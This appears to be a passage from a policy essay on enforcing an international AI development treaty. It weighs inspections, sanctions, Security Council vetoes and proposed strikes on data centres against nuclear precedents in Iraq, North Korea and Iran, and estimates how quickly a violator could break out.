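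For AI, the lesson is to make short-notice inspections routine. If every large developer expected a few each year, requesting one would no longer amount to an accusation.

### Monitoring and surrendered hardware

Iraq is the best-documented case of a state that gave up its equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a special commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. In December 1998 they left, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Inspectors didn't return until November 2002.

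American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Disarmament had largely worked, but Iraq had kept poor records and behaved as if it had something to hide, so other governments couldn't be sure. The bombing then ended the inspections that might have convinced them.

Iraq had also just lost a war, which is unlikely to be true of the United States or China if either is ordered to give up its chips. A smaller state might obey such an order, and inspectors could count the chips as they left. But a developer that had surrendered 10,000 chips could keep its new training method on a memory stick and use it on rented chips abroad.

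### Sanctions and the Security Council

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, because its measurements and American satellite images suggested the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA took the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium plants until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the request. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and made them much harsher over the next decade, but North Korea tested five more bombs.

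Sanctions achieved more in Iran. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, and eight and a half years later, in July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from most of them. The United States left the deal in 2018.

Cutting off chips would be the most damaging AI sanction. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten with. It could offer to ease the restrictions in return for compliance and restore them after a violation, but this would work only if China believed the offer. Sanctions also work slowly, and RAND found that the threat of later punishment deters less as AGI seems closer.

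The Security Council is even weaker against a great power, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. They can also use the veto to protect allies. In October 2017 UN and OPCW investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

Voting rules affect whether a decision passes. In November 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board told Iran to account for its enriched uranium without delay. Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that 19 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and 12 abstained. China alone could have blocked that decision under the MIRI draft's consensus rule.

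Great powers have usually responded to each other's violations by leaving the agreement. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and withdrew five years later. Finke notes that Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, alleging American violations. The forum post *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, about a plan for an AI slowdown, rates the collapse of a deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. If that is right, a response that drives the other side out of the deal may do more damage than a small violation.

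### The case for force

Scher and colleagues assume that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If so, a state that learns of a forbidden project may not have time for sanctions. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to order limited strikes, and that a clear threat would make strikes less likely to be needed. A government that thinks superintelligence will make it rich or powerful might ignore a warning about safety but still fear losing its data centres. They also say that an agreement that provides for the use of force can restrict it.

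Under their restrictions, the acting state must publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It has to limit harm to civilians and end the action when the forbidden work ends. It may not annex territory, overthrow a government or seize resources. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a related proposal that relies on threats without a treaty. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", rival powers deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Their actions could escalate from spying to cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data or disable a data centre's cooling. The proposal recommends building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did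 with missile silos. Each side must also know in advance what the other is prepared to do, or it could mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

### Law, escalation and pretext

Scher and colleagues base their legal case on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but few would regard a training run, let alone a change to training code, as such an attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Members of an AI treaty could agree not to object to attacks on each other's data centres, but they can't agree to this on behalf of states that never joined, and the draft would allow attacks on those states too.

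Escalation is the most serious objection when the target is one of the main developers, the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and a strike on a data centre in either country could start a war between them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that threats of sabotage work only if each side believes its rival would carry them out. It also expects such deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let developers achieve more with fewer resources. But it accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research.

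Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that would need answers before anyone relied on force, such as how a state could show that its strike would hit only data centres and what emergency channels could keep the conflict from escalating. The US-China incident channel might eventually serve as one. For now, force is a credible threat mainly against weaker states, which is likely to make the rules seem less fair to them.

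The third worry is that a government could use the treaty as a pretext for an attack. Under the draft, the attacker decides whether its evidence is credible, and the other members review the case only afterwards, when the damage is done and the evidence may be gone.

### What happened in Iran

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, according to its latest report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In the report, director general Rafael Grossi says that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities breach the UN Charter.

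The attacks destroyed equipment, and Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that they had stopped enrichment. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. But before the first attack, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. Now they cannot say where Iran keeps its 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or whether it still has it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If enriched further, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs.

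An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows the trade-off especially clearly. Iran declared the new site on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. No inspector has ever seen the plant, and its exact location is still unconfirmed, according to Reuters, as cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran says it will not open the damaged sites until the war is permanently over. This does not prove that Iran is making a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that the agency's inability to check is a gap in its knowledge, not evidence of diversion. An AI audit body would need to say the same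 if an accused state shut it out, or someone could use its uncertainty to argue for war.

Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The Business Times notes that military action has followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, and other governments will have noticed. That sequence doesn't prove the accusation, and the accusation serves Iran's interests, but a state that expects attackers to use an inspector's report to choose targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. A promise to attack only dangerous facilities may not reassure anyone, because the opening strikes of the 2026 war also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

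### Responding to code that someone has copied

Even if the Council agreed at once, the MIRI procedure would take about three weeks: five days for the explanation, one for access and perhaps two weeks for the inspection. The response would take additional time. Whether three weeks is fast enough depends on what the violator is doing.

| Violation | Time the violator needs |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s | About five years |
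| The same run on 2,000 H100s | About two weeks |
| The same run on 100,000 H100s | About seven hours |
| The agent's trials for the 20 per cent saving, on 16 H100s | Five days |
| Sending the finished code to another country | Seconds |

The procedure works well against a small hidden cluster but is too slow for a large declared data centre that suddenly breaks the rules. In that case, only continuous monitoring and the power to stop a job would help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A 30-day run would then take over eight years, which would give even a slow council time to act.

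That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the computing threshold at which a policy stops being effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four years, the five-year run on 16 H100s would take 22 days, so a three-week inquiry would end at about the same time as the run.

States could lengthen breakout time by dismantling chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because people want to go on using existing AI, and they count on inspections and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

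Other states could also respond to a violation by returning to the race themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this response under an agreement in which the chips enforce the rules. If inspectors learn of a violation almost immediately, the violator has perhaps a few hours to gain a decisive advantage. But a state that had secretly prepared ways around the restrictions could start at full speed while its rivals were still working out how to unlock their own chips.

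None of these responses can take back a training method, because a developer that surrenders code may have kept copies and its engineers will remember how the method works. Similarly, Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the resulting model provides "information, not a warning". Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. States might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify.

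The best time to act is therefore before the finding. A treaty could require a developer to preserve its logs and stop its research agents as soon as its government receives a formal notice of concern. Most developers ordered to do this would be innocent. Idling a 20,000-chip research cluster for five days would cost about $7 million at $3 per chip-hour, so ten false alarms would cost about $72 million. Compensation from a common fund would make that loss bearable, but it could not undo ten mistaken air strikes. A penalty for repeated baseless notices would discourage governments from using them to slow down a rival's companies.

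If the method has already spread, the audit body can still limit its use by keeping it off the approved list and lowering the computing limits to match the gain. The lower limits would restrict every member because of one developer's violation, including states that had followed the rules. The violator's government could also veto them after thirty days.
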